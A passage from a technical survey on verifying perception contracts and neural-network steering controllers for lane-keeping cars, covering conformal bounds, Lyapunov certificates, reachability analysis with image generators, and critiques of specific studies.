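The contracts are clearly better than the discs at describing harmless errors, although the safe regions make both methods look better than they are. Astorga and colleagues justify the relaxed invariant by saying that a car with V₃ below 1.0 is already close to the centre and well aligned, but this limit allows a car parallel to the lane to be a metre from the centre. Half of the regions lie within 0.6 m of the centre, where no percept can raise V₃ above 1.0 in one step, so any contract that accepts every percept there is correct. If the discs score 100% in these 20 regions, they accept only about 84% of the harmless training percepts in the other ten safe regions.

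The contracts also cover headings only up to 15 degrees, so they have the same gap as the discs. The general theorem is sound, but it requires the contract to hold in every state the car can reach.

Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. Astorga and colleagues use a second solver, Z3, to detect these false counterexamples. If Gurobi finds no other counterexamples, they treat the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they have technically not proved it.

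They also tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. This is more realistic than drawing states uniformly, because the car's own motion determines which states appear. In the safe regions, the contracts correctly classified 99.91% of percepts as harmless or harmful, a share the study calls "precision". At 20 images per second, that is still one wrong classification about every 56 seconds, if the errors are evenly spread. In the other regions, precision was 79.6%.

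A contract can expose perception errors that cause no failure during a particular drive. In one image, LaneNet detects two lanes on a three-lane road and places the car in the wrong one. At low speed the invariant still holds after the next step, but at higher speed it would not. A monitor that checks only the car's position would miss the error at low speed, but the percept still violates the contract, which requires it to be safe at every speed in the range.

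### Contracts without the true state

Such a monitor needs the car's true position, which is not available on an ordinary road. Mitra and colleagues explain that the same problem prevents neural network verification tools from checking a contract. These tools relate a network's output to its input pixels, while a contract relates the output to the true state, which isn't among the inputs.

One way around this is to reverse the contract. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps a perceived value to a set that should contain the true one, and a controller can use this set while the vehicle is moving. The method was tested on a quadcopter that locates its landing pad with a camera.

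Miao and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulated car that uses LaneNet to follow its lane and another network, Yolo, to detect the vehicle ahead. A neural network trained on recorded errors estimates which states could have produced the current percept, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without it. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to true states outside the estimated sets. The scenarios test adaptive cruise control, so the recovery rate does not measure lane-keeping.

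*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) narrows the conditions under which a contract has to hold by dividing states and environments further wherever the data or the safety requirement calls for it. It covers flight systems with 6 and 12 state variables, compared with the car's three, and identifies conditions, such as a low sun, that may make a landing unsafe.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require a contract to preserve stability as well as safety. An error function must decrease for every percept in the set, so the aircraft in their landing example converges to its intended path. They show that this definition includes the earlier contracts as special cases, and use it to find the lighting conditions in which the landing system remains stable.

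### Starting from the measured errors

Hsieh and colleagues choose the largest error that is safe and then measure how often LaneNet's error stays within it. Conformal prediction instead starts from measured errors and computes a bound that a new error will fall within with a chosen probability. A separate calculation must then determine whether that bound is small enough for safety.

For a single image, if 299 errors have been measured, a new error will be no larger than the 270th smallest with at least 90% probability. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, but the new error must be exchangeable with the measured ones, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. That condition fails if the measurements come from dry days and the car then drives in fog.

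Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable either. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to compute a bound for each time step and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 90% confidence over three seconds of the small car's driving, each of the 30 steps needs 99.67% confidence. With 299 recorded drives, the bound at each step is the largest error seen at that step. Covering a ten-minute trip this way would require at least 59,999 recorded drives.

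The alternative is to treat each drive as one data point and record, for example, its largest error. Nine drives are enough for a 90% bound over a whole drive, though the bound may be very loose. Newer methods tighten the bound by letting it vary between time steps.

Geng and colleagues let the bound depend on the state instead of the time, because a sensor may do worse at high speed or in certain orientations. Hsieh and colleagues used cells for the same reason. A search algorithm chooses the state regions to keep the reachable sets small, and the confidence level applies to the whole drive. The earlier version (2025) tested the approach on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The later version also tested it on a 1/10-scale racing car that uses lidar. In both cases, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than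 with bounds based on time. Neither study uses lane markings.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) tests lane-following. It draws 2,000 independent starting states and checks whether the car stays in its lane for a given number of steps from each one. The share that passes gives a lower bound on the probability of safety across the whole starting region. If all 2,000 passed, the probability would be at least 99.77% with 99% confidence. This bound applies to whole drives, so it doesn't shrink with every image as a per-image precision does, but it covers only drives of the tested length.

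A statistical bound can also be used to design the controller. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a feedback controller together, using a calibrated bound on perception error that varies with the state. On a 1/10-scale driving task with lidar, it kept every run safe, compared with the 93% reported for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds with certainty if the error bound is valid, so the only uncertainty comes from the calibration.

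Another option is to keep the probabilities in the model of perception. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that count how often a network reports each value for each known true value. These frequencies become the probabilities in a Markov model, from which software computes the chance that an aircraft leaves its taxiway. The result is easier to interpret than a precision map, but the basic model underestimates the risk from persistent errors because it assumes that each reported value depends only on the current state.

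All these bounds apply to the conditions in which the data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs, uses it to compute a safety guarantee, and then separately tests whether the guarantee still holds on data from the deployment environment.

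## Verifying a neural network that replaces the steering law

The box proof for the Stanley law works because the heading error cancels when the formula is substituted into the car's equations. A steering network has no such formula. It computes a steering angle from the cross-track error d and the heading error ψ, using perhaps a few hundred trained constants that have no meaning on their own. Software can evaluate and bound this function, but nobody can simplify it by hand. The studies below leave out perception and examine only the steering.

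### Training from a teacher or a reward

In imitation learning, the network learns to copy another controller, called the teacher. The training program collects states, records the teacher's steering angle in each, and adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared difference between its angles and the teacher's. The teacher can be the Stanley law, but copying a slower controller saves more computing time. In simulations reported in *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Reed, Berger and colleagues, 2023), a predictive controller needed about 100 ms per command on a straight path and a steering network needed 0.08 ms.

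A teacher can also use information that the network won't have on the road. Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, trained a network on a predictive controller that used the car's future speed changes, which were available from recorded drives. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of earlier inputs, and it steers using only present and past measurements.

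Reinforcement learning trains the network without a teacher. The network steers a simulated car and receives a reward at each step, for example a higher one for staying near the lane centre and a lower one for jerky steering. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A controller can earn a high total reward and still steer badly in states it rarely visits.

Many projects combine several kinds of training. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the network to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, then train it further for a stability proof. The regulator is a standard linear law that balances tracking errors against steering effort. Starting the second stage from random constants often fails, because a random controller can make the car unstable.

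### How much error the box absorbs

Suppose a network imitates the Stanley law with a steering error ε. The law adds the heading error directly to the steering angle, so ε has the same effect as an equally large error in the perceived heading. The error budget for perception therefore applies to the network too.

The starting box, with offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, allows for up to 4 degrees of either error. A box with headings up to 21 degrees allows for errors up to 10 degrees, but the network then has to meet the limit over a larger region.

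The limit applies to the largest error in the box, while training reduces the average. Consider two networks:

- Network A steers 4 degrees too far left in every state.
- Network B copies the Stanley law exactly, except when the car is more than 1.0 m left of the centre. There it steers 20 degrees too far left.

The faulty states make up a twelfth of the starting box, so B's mean error is only 1.7 degrees. The box proof covers A, which settles 0.44 m left of the centre. With B, a car that starts 1.2 m left of the centre drifts outward and crosses the 2.0 m boundary after about 3.4 seconds. A test drive that began near the lane centre would reveal no error in B.

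One way to verify a network is therefore to prove that its steering angle stays within 4 degrees of the Stanley law's throughout the box. This is stricter than necessary, since a network may differ by more than that and still be safe, for example if it steers harder toward the centre. The alternative is to prove directly that no step leads out of the box.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Both proofs need bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. The following network has two neurons of the most common type, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

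h₁ = max(0, ψ + 0.16d)

h₂ = max(0, −ψ − 0.16d)

δ = h₁ − h₂

The network simplifies to δ = ψ + 0.16d, which is within 0.1 degrees of the Stanley law in the starting box. A verifier still processes it neuron by neuron, as it would a network too large to simplify.

Take the cell of states in which the car is 0.8 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points 0 to 0.2 rad back toward it. The front axle moves toward the centre if ψ − δ is positive. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges forward through the network:

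1. The quantity p = ψ + 0.16d lies between 0 − 0.192 = −0.192 and 0.2 − 0.128 = 0.072.
2. So h₁ lies between 0 and 0.072, and h₂ between 0 and 0.192.
3. So δ lies between −0.192 and 0.072.
4. So ψ − δ is at least 0 − 0.072 = −0.072.

The result is inconclusive because the bound could be negative. Interval bounds don't track the relationship between ψ and δ, so the last step combines ψ = 0 with δ = 0.072, even though δ reaches 0.072 only when ψ is 0.2.

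Linear bounds keep it. Over the range of p, the graph of h₁ lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, and h₂ lies above any line −αp with α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 0.727 gives:

h₁ ≤ 0.273p + 0.052

h₂ ≥ −0.727p

δ ≤ p + 0.052 = ψ + 0.16d + 0.052

ψ − δ ≥ −0.16d − 0.052 ≥ 0.128 − 0.052 = 0.076

The heading error cancels again, and the bound is positive, so the axle moves inward from every state in the cell. The true minimum is 0.128. With α = 0, the bound would be −0.017 and the proof would fail.

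Splitting the cell tightens the bound. If we cut the cell at ψ = 0.1, both neurons are fixed in the lower half, one on and one off, so the bound there is exact. In the upper half, the bound is 0.088.

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control problems. The tool treats the car's equations and the network as one calculation, with linear bounds for neurons and for other operations such as sines and products. It works backward from the output to the inputs and can adjust slopes such as α to tighten the bounds.

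The tool first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds over the whole region in a single pass, and then splits whatever remains undecided. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a different method for the network itself. They describe each undecided ReLU exactly, with a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and give the problem to an optimisation solver. This avoids the gap between 0.076 and 0.128, but the number of on-off combinations can double with each undecided neuron.

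### Why reachable sets grow

The same method can bound the car's state over many steps. The software encloses all possible next states in a box, uses that box as the next input, and repeats. If the box includes states the car can't reach, they become part of the starting set for the next step.

When the small electric car uses the two-neuron network and starts within 10 cm of the centre and 0.02 rad (1.1 degrees) of the lane direction, its front axle never gets further than 10 cm from the centre. With interval bounds, however, the computed offset range grows by 16% to 22% per step. It reaches 0.60 m after one second and passes the 2.0 m boundary after 1.7 seconds, so the proof fails.

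Linear bounds reduce the growth to less than 3% per step at small angles, but even this growth accumulates. If the software also treats "neuron on" and "neuron off" as separate cases, the network is exactly linear in each case and the enclosure shrinks. However, the software then has more cases to examine, and their number can multiply from step to step.

Checking an invariant avoids accumulating error over many steps because the verifier computes only one step from each cell. The verifier can divide the starting box into cells as small as necessary.

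### Proving that an error function falls

A box may not be invariant for a network that steers from the rear axle's position, or for a car with more state variables. In those cases, researchers often look for a Lyapunov function V, which must be zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. V can also be a network. The verifier treats the change in V over one step as a single calculation and shows that the change is negative.

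As with the cells in the LaneNet study, this doesn't guarantee that the car stays in the checked region, so the proof has to use a level set of V that fits inside it. Level sets are usually curved, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition for every state in a surrounding box:

(V falls by at least a fixed fraction, and the next state is in the box) or V ≥ ρ

States with V ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically because they lie outside the level set. The same method works for a discrete-time barrier certificate B, with the condition "B > 0 now, or B ≤ 0 after the next step".

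Close to the target, V can decrease only slightly, and rounding or loose bounds can hide the decrease. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows that the car gets close to its path, but not that the error tends to zero.

Training can search for V and the steering network together. In counterexample-guided training, the program looks for states where V does not decrease, adds them to the training data, and repeats until a verifier finds none. Certified training instead adjusts both networks to improve the verifier's bounds. Gradient methods can do this because the bounds change smoothly enough with the networks' constants. Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

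For complex systems, a single certificate function can be too hard to learn or check. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) splits the task across a sequence of certificates that together give the guarantee for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

### A recurrent controller at highway speed

Quan and colleagues designed their recurrent controller for 70 to 100 km/h, using road data from drives on Korean national highways. The four state variables in their vehicle model are the offset at a point ahead of the car, the rate at which the sideways error changes, the heading error and the turning rate. The model assumes no tyre slip, but the turning rate follows the steering with a delay fitted to experiments.

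The network uses tanh neurons, whose output always lies between zero and the input. The proof allows each neuron to be any function that obeys this limit, and treats the car's speed as an unknown value within a fixed range. A solver then looks for a single quadratic function V of the car's state and the network's memory that decreases for every combination of speed and neuron outputs within these limits. The method scales well because one V covers all these combinations without dividing the states into cells, but it can reject a safe network whose neurons never produce the worst outputs the limits allow.

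The result is a bound on V that the software updates during the drive:

next bound = 0.81 × present bound + allowance for disturbances + allowance for the bend

Unlike the growing boxes, this bound levels off at about 5.3 times the sum of the two allowances if both stay constant. The bound on V then gives a bound on the offset ahead of the car.

On the training roads, the network performed much like its teacher. On a simulated test road with new curvatures and speeds, it differed slightly from the teacher, but the offset stayed within the computed bound. Quan and colleagues don't specify a lane width that the bound must fit within, so the experiment tests whether the bound is valid, not whether it is tight enough to keep a car in its lane.

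The printed stability condition is also flawed because it requires V to fall in every step however the road curves, which is impossible when a perfectly centred car enters a bend. The condition for the reachable set allows for the bend, so it is the more sensible basis for a guarantee.

A larger concern is that Quan and colleagues' vehicle model leaves out understeer. In a steady turn, it turns as sharply as the kinematic bicycle, which is a poor basis for a proof at these speeds. The proof allows for unknown speed but not for understeer. They argue that slip is small in lane-keeping and that a kinematic model avoids uncertain tyre data.

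### A certificate on a one-eighth-scale car

Reed and colleagues take their method from Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), who applied counterexample-guided training to a steering law and a Lyapunov function together.

Reed and colleagues applied this to the rear-axle bicycle model on a straight path. Their V is a control Lyapunov function, meaning that in every state of the checked region, some permitted steering angle makes V decrease. This region is a ring between radii of 0.2 and 0.8, with distance in metres and heading in radians. The largest level set that fits inside allows the car to be up to 0.66 m from the path. If the car starts on the path at an angle of 0.4 rad (23 degrees), a smaller level set guarantees that it stays within 0.48 m of the path.

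The certificate extends to bends without new training. If V needs only part of the steering range on a straight path, the rest is available to follow the curve. With a steering limit of 45 degrees, the certificate covers bends with a radius of at least 1.3 m. The paper's calculation uses a wheelbase of 30 cm, although the test car's wheelbase is 34 cm. The correct value raises the minimum radius to about 1.4 m, which does not affect the obstacle-avoidance path, whose tightest bend has a radius of 2.5 m.

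The test car drove at 0.5 m/s in a room with a motion-capture system, which supplied its position. When the controller chose the steering angle that lowers V fastest, it steered constantly at full lock, and the car kept overshooting the path. Reed and colleagues instead have the controller try 31 steering angles at each step, predict the next state for each, and pick the one with the best combination of low V and gentle steering. The car then converged to the path even from some starting points outside the guaranteed set.

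The guarantee doesn't fully apply to this program. V is used to prove that a suitable steering angle exists, but the program may choose a gentler one that lets V increase. For the guarantee to hold, the program would need to reject every angle that lets V increase and check that at least one of the 31 angles remains.

They also compared four controllers in simulation, with 50 runs per path. The straight path had an obstacle just outside the area that the certificate allows the car to use. The curved path was a circle with a radius of 4 m.

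| Controller | Straight path: runs without a collision | Straight path: steady error | Circle: steady error | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering chosen with V | 50 of 50 | 0.0003 m | 0.16 m | about 1 ms |
| Steering network trained with V | 50 of 50 | 0.017 m | 0.62 m | 0.1 ms |
| Predictive, low steering cost | 50 of 50 | 0.005 m | 0.31 m | 100 to 120 ms |
| Predictive, high steering cost | 12 of 50 | 0.057 m | 0.85 m | 100 to 110 ms |

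The steering network in the second row avoided the obstacle every time, but on the circle it ran 0.62 m off the path, nearly twice the car's wheelbase. It was trained for a straight path, and extending it to bends requires extra steering that the network doesn't supply. The first controller can add that steering because it sets each angle afresh. The two predictive controllers differ only in how strongly they penalise steering, so their results are better evidence about tuning than about predictive control in general.

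### The path-tracking benchmark

Path tracking has since become a standard test for learned Lyapunov functions. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version, a car with a wheelbase of 1.0 m follows a circle of radius 10 m at 2.0 m/s. The model is again the rear-axle bicycle, with a steering limit of 40 degrees and a time step of 0.05 s. They take the set-up from Wu and colleagues (2023), who adapted the approach of Chang, Roohi and Gao to discrete time.

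Their steering network has 177 trained parameters. They pair it with six kinds of Lyapunov function. Some are positive by construction, so for those the verifier only has to check that the function decreases. After certifying the training region, with offsets up to 3 m and headings up to 3 rad, the software checks successive rings around it until one fails. The table gives the area of the certified level set for four of the six kinds, averaged over five training runs.

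| Lyapunov function | Within the training region | After expansion | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |
| Convex network with a quadratic term | 9.3 | 16.2 | 156 s |
| PLNet, a network held between two quadratic bounds | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Plain quadratic function | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

For path tracking, the more flexible functions brought little benefit. The plain quadratic function, which has no network in it, certified by far the largest expanded region and took half the time. On an inverted pendulum, however, PLNet's average region was 2.5 times as large as the quadratic function's, so the result isn't general.

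The areas are in metres times radians, so they are hard for a driver to interpret. The quadratic function's region came from a checked box that extended on average to 6.4 m in offset and 6.4 rad in heading. A heading of 6.4 rad is more than a full turn, so part of the box repeats directions already covered at smaller angles, and an offset of 6.4 m is well outside any lane.

The benchmark therefore proves stability but not lane-keeping. Every smaller level set of the same function is also invariant, provided it still surrounds the small neighbourhood that the verifier left out. An engineer can prove lane-keeping by taking the largest level set that fits inside the lane and checking that it contains the starting states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli don't report the size of that set, which would be the more useful figure for a car.

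### Checking the program as well as the network

A steering network runs inside a program that loads its constants, scales its inputs and limits its output. All the proofs above could hold even if this program contained a fault like the zero speed in Saeed and colleagues' benchmark. Nenchev and colleagues' CoCoSaFe framework checks the controller's C++ code against a controlled invariant set.

None of the paper's three lane-keeping controllers is a neural network. They are the Stanley law and the predictive controller described earlier, and a proportional-integral controller, which steers from the present errors and the accumulated offset. The checker found a violation in 2.5 minutes. The Stanley law failed with a gain of 2 per second but passed with a gain of 4. In the failures, the car was travelling fast at a large angle to the road, and the controller steered too little. The paper's version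 of the Stanley law uses the offset of the rear axle, so the heading error doesn't cancel as it does in the original proof.

The predictive controller passed, and it is similar in form to a neural network. Nenchev and colleagues computed its solutions in advance and stored them as 144 linear steering rules, each covering a different part of the state space. A ReLU network is also a collection of linear rules, although they are not listed explicitly. CBMC can still handle a rule table of this size.

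The one network in the study controls the distance to the car ahead. It has a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, and its training combined imitation of recorded driving with reinforcement learning that rewarded safety, efficiency and comfort. CBMC couldn't settle even this small network within an hour, so Nenchev and colleagues divided the task:

1. Check the complete program, with the real network, at two individual states.
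2. Replace the network with one that has three hidden neurons, and check the surrounding code for all inputs.
3. Check the real network separately with Marabou, a verifier made for networks.

The whole procedure took 21.4 minutes, including one minute for Marabou. It found a counterexample in which the car ahead brakes hard and the network, despite being trained with a reward for safety, doesn't brake enough.

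The same procedure should work for a steering network. The lane-keeping sets consist of 8 to 74 linear inequalities, depending on the speed, and Marabou accepts such conditions. A weakness is that the second step proves the surrounding code correct for a different network. Nenchev and colleagues also warn that rounding errors in computer arithmetic make network proofs particularly difficult. A verifier that uses exact numbers may approve a steering angle that the car's computer rounds to a slightly different value, so the proof needs a margin.

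### Which results are comparable

| Study | Learned part | Vehicle model | Road | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Recurrent steering network | Kinematic, with delayed turning | Highway bends | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Reed and colleagues | Lyapunov function and steering network | Rear-axle bicycle | Straight, extended to bends | 1.8 km/h |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Steering network and Lyapunov function | Rear-axle bicycle | Circle of 10 m radius | 7.2 km/h |
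| Nenchev and colleagues | None for lane-keeping | Linearised rear-axle kinematics | Bends | 1 to 130 km/h |

The studies in the table differ in car, road, speed and the property they prove, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Comparisons are fair only within a study, such as the comparison of six Lyapunov functions on one circle. Only Reed and colleagues drove a physical vehicle, at walking pace or below.

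None of the four measures the offset at the front axle, so they need level sets or other slanted shapes instead of a plain box, as the proof for Alice does. A steering network for the small electric car could use the simpler front-axle box. Its verifier would divide two inputs into cells and would not need to learn a Lyapunov function.

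## Verifying networks that steer directly from images

An end-to-end network receives an image instead of the cross-track and heading errors, so it has too many inputs for a verifier to divide into cells. The smallest images in this research have 128 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's brightness range in two would give 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38.

The lane requirement concerns the car's position, and even a faster computer would not provide a formula for the images the camera can take from each position. Many verification studies let every pixel of a recorded image vary slightly, but this describes sensor noise better than fog or darkness. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a range wide enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also contains images that no camera could take.

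### Four substitutes for the camera

Researchers replace the camera with something a verifier can analyse. Each substitute depends on a different assumption.

| Substitute | How it produces images | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | A neural network turns a position and a few random numbers into an image | Every image the real camera could take is close to one the generator can produce |
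| World model | A network turns a position, and sometimes physical quantities such as lighting, into an image | The chosen inputs account for all the differences that matter |
| Camera geometry | Formulas place known objects in the picture | The shape, colour and position of everything visible are known |
| Changes to recorded images | A formula alters pictures taken at known positions | Real conditions change the pictures in the same way |

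Camera geometry is the easiest to follow by hand. Suppose the small electric car has a forward-facing camera on its centreline, with images 100 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view. If the car is parallel to the lane and y metres left of the centre, a point on the left boundary Z metres ahead appears this many pixels left of the middle of the image:

50 × (2.0 − y) / Z

At a distance of 5 m, the boundary is 15 pixels from the middle if y is 0.5 m, and 14 pixels if y is 0.6 m. If a cell contains all offsets between these two, only the pixels near the edges of the paint are uncertain. A verifier can handle such a set of images, but the formula leaves out worn paint, shadows, hills and other cars. The geometric methods in the survey by Mitra and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, and their case studies are drones and aircraft landing.

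*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends the geometric approach to scenes with several moving parts. An engineer divides the image into objects and specifies how each one shifts or rotates when the state changes. Software computes upper and lower bounds for every pixel of each object, layers the objects into one image, and passes the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain every state the simulated system can reach.

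Estornell and colleagues tested six-layer networks on three standard control tasks, a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-link arm. Bounding one colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds, compared with at most 2.5 seconds for 10 by 10 pixels, and the larger pictures tended to give looser bounds. Applying the method to a lane would also require modelling perspective. In the example above, moving the car 0.5 m sideways shifts the boundary 5 pixels at a distance of 5 m but only 1.25 pixels at 20 m, so the painted line can't be shifted as a rigid object. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

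### From position to image to steering

Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced the generator method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), using the aircraft-taxiing test case with a speed of 5 m/s. They collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200 m stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates an image for a given position and an opposing network learns to distinguish generated images from the originals. Because most verifiers can't handle the generator's convolutional layers, they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its output. The inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning but allow for differences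 between images from the same position, such as where the centreline dashes appear.

Connecting the generator to the aircraft's own network gives one large network with four inputs instead of 128. The verification then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the offsets and headings into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. If the grid covers the same range as the training images, each cell is 17 cm wide and spans 0.47 degrees.
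2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all its positions and all latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the aircraft's next offset and heading.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps these bounds as reachable, and repeat from there.

The aircraft's steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated offset and θ the estimated heading error. The angles must be in degrees, since in radians an offset of 10 m would turn the wheel through more than a full circle.

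In one cell, the aircraft is about 5 m left of the centreline and points 0 to 0.47 degrees further left. With exact estimates, it would steer 3.7 to 4.0 degrees to the right. If the generated images lead to steering angles anywhere from 3 to 5 degrees to the right, and each step lasts one second, the aircraft ends the step 4.98 to 5.20 m left of the centreline, pointing 2.5 to 5.0 degrees to the right. These bounds overlap 12 cells, so the next step of the analysis has to start from all of them.

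The method proves everything that follows once the generator has produced an image, but it assumes that the camera would have taken a similar image. Here that means assuming both that the generator's images resemble X-Plane's and that X-Plane's images resemble those of a real runway.

The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset within the 10 m limits if its heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outward. For starting offsets up to 10 m and headings up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks to a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and then stops changing. This region is an inductive invariant, so the aircraft remains there indefinitely if its images match the generator's.

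Only the first result covers runway departures. The 16-second result does not show that the aircraft stayed on the runway throughout. An aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10 degrees outward goes about 36 cm beyond the edge, even with exact percepts.

The choice of generator also affects what the proof covers. Some latent values near the ends of their range produced flawed images, so Katz and colleagues narrowed it from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations. They also trained a second small generator directly against the image-distinguishing network, but it produced only views between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator could have succeeded without covering any view that contains a dash.

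### Tighter bounds and better generators

In the 12-cell example, the bounds combine the most leftward heading with the weakest correction, even if no single image produces both. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces this error by putting the equations of motion into the same calculation as the generator and the controller. It also analyses several steps together, so the software rounds the reachable set up to whole cells less often. On the runway problem, the original method's final reachable set was 2.75 times as large as the new method's.

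Both methods were also tested on a harder problem, in which a car must brake for an obstacle. The colour images in this problem contain 24 times as many numbers as the runway images. The original method could not prove any starting state safe, while the new one could prove some safe.

Akinwande and colleagues address a different weakness of GANs. A latent variable has no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof over its range includes. In their world model, each extra input is a physical quantity such as lighting. The version for colour braking images has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier GAN, and its pixel error is 38% lower. A 50,000-parameter version for the runway has 10% lower error than the 232,000-parameter generator of Katz and colleagues.

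However, the one benchmark they verified completely uses the older greyscale GAN, not the new world model. They found that 6,536 of its 10,000 cells are safe, and they found an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. With the colour world model, they settled 82% of the cells in 550 hours of GPU time. Nearly all of the remaining cells had not yet been analysed.

The colour result also depends on a simplified perception network, which has 98,000 constants and an average distance error of 0.38 m. The software verified 120 cells with this network in ten GPU-hours. A network with a different design and 1.73 million constants had an average error of only 0.17 m, but the software verified just 10 cells with it in the same time. An engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get a less accurate one.

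Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables. Their world model produces exactly one 96 by 96 greyscale image for each state. Based on the published layer sizes, the world model has about 31,000 parameters and the controller about 37,000. Training penalises errors mainly in the parts of the image that influence the controller, and also penalises differences between the controller's responses to real and generated images.

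In simulated braking, the controller's response to a generated image differed from its response to the matching camera image by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.123 for a GAN. The computed range for the safety margin was 0.48 m wide, compared with 1.83 m for the GAN. But part of this advantage comes from leaving out variation found on real roads, such as changes in light, which the proof can't cover if each position has only one image.

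Geng and colleagues also use simulations to decide how to split the undecided cells. Some contain both safe and unsafe states, so the software cuts them across the likely boundary, which it estimates from 1,000 simulations. Others are too wide because they produce too many different images. For each of these, it tries halving the cell along each state variable, simulates the system from the centre of each half, and makes the cut that changes the controller's actions most. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, this left 8.2% of the starting set undecided, while halving every variable at once left 21.9%. The simulations affect only which cells the software splits and in what order, so a poor estimate can't produce a false proof.

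### Generated images of a lane

*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, brought the generator method to lane-following. It combines a learned lane detector with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and uses a generator to link the car's state to images. Ma adds certified training and an arrangement of several controllers that gives stronger guarantees. The experiments use the driving simulator CARLA.

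Ma and four colleagues extended the approach in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, where a single network steers from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. The network first learns to imitate a conventional controller, and further training then narrows the verifier's bounds on the car's path. The generator has ten latent variables and was trained on 20,000 CARLA images of several towns and conditions, with offsets up to 0.8 m and headings up to 8.6 degrees.

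The car counts as safe if its offset stays within 1.0 m. The study bases its probability bound on 2,000 starting states. For each one, the verifier computes a reachable set that allows for every latent value at every step. The published formula subtracts 3.0 percentage points from the share of starting states that are verified, so the 95% confidence bound can't exceed 97.0%.

The researchers also adapted the generator to a 1/10-scale car in a miniature city, using 400 photographs they labelled by hand. They evaluated this car with the same 1.0 m limit. Unless that figure is already scaled, it corresponds to 10 m for a full-size car, which is far outside any lane.

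### Blending two recorded pictures

Ghalan and colleagues do not need a generator. In CARLA, they place the camera at the same point on the road twice, first in clear weather and then in fog, at night or under a low sun. They blend the two pictures:

image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image)

The strength s is a single number from 0 to 1, so the verifier has one unknown at each position instead of thousands. It divides the range of s into 16 parts and bounds the steering angle in each.

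With so few unknowns, the networks can be larger. Ghalan and colleagues trained two networks for a highway and two for a city arterial road. In each pair, one was trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions. The highway networks use colour images of 84 by 28 pixels and have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons. The arterial networks needed larger images and have 50,944 and 101,888 neurons.

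The car is 2.164 m wide and the lane 3.5 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. For a small steering error ε in radians that lasts T seconds, the kinematic bicycle model gives a sideways movement of about

v²T²ε / (2L)

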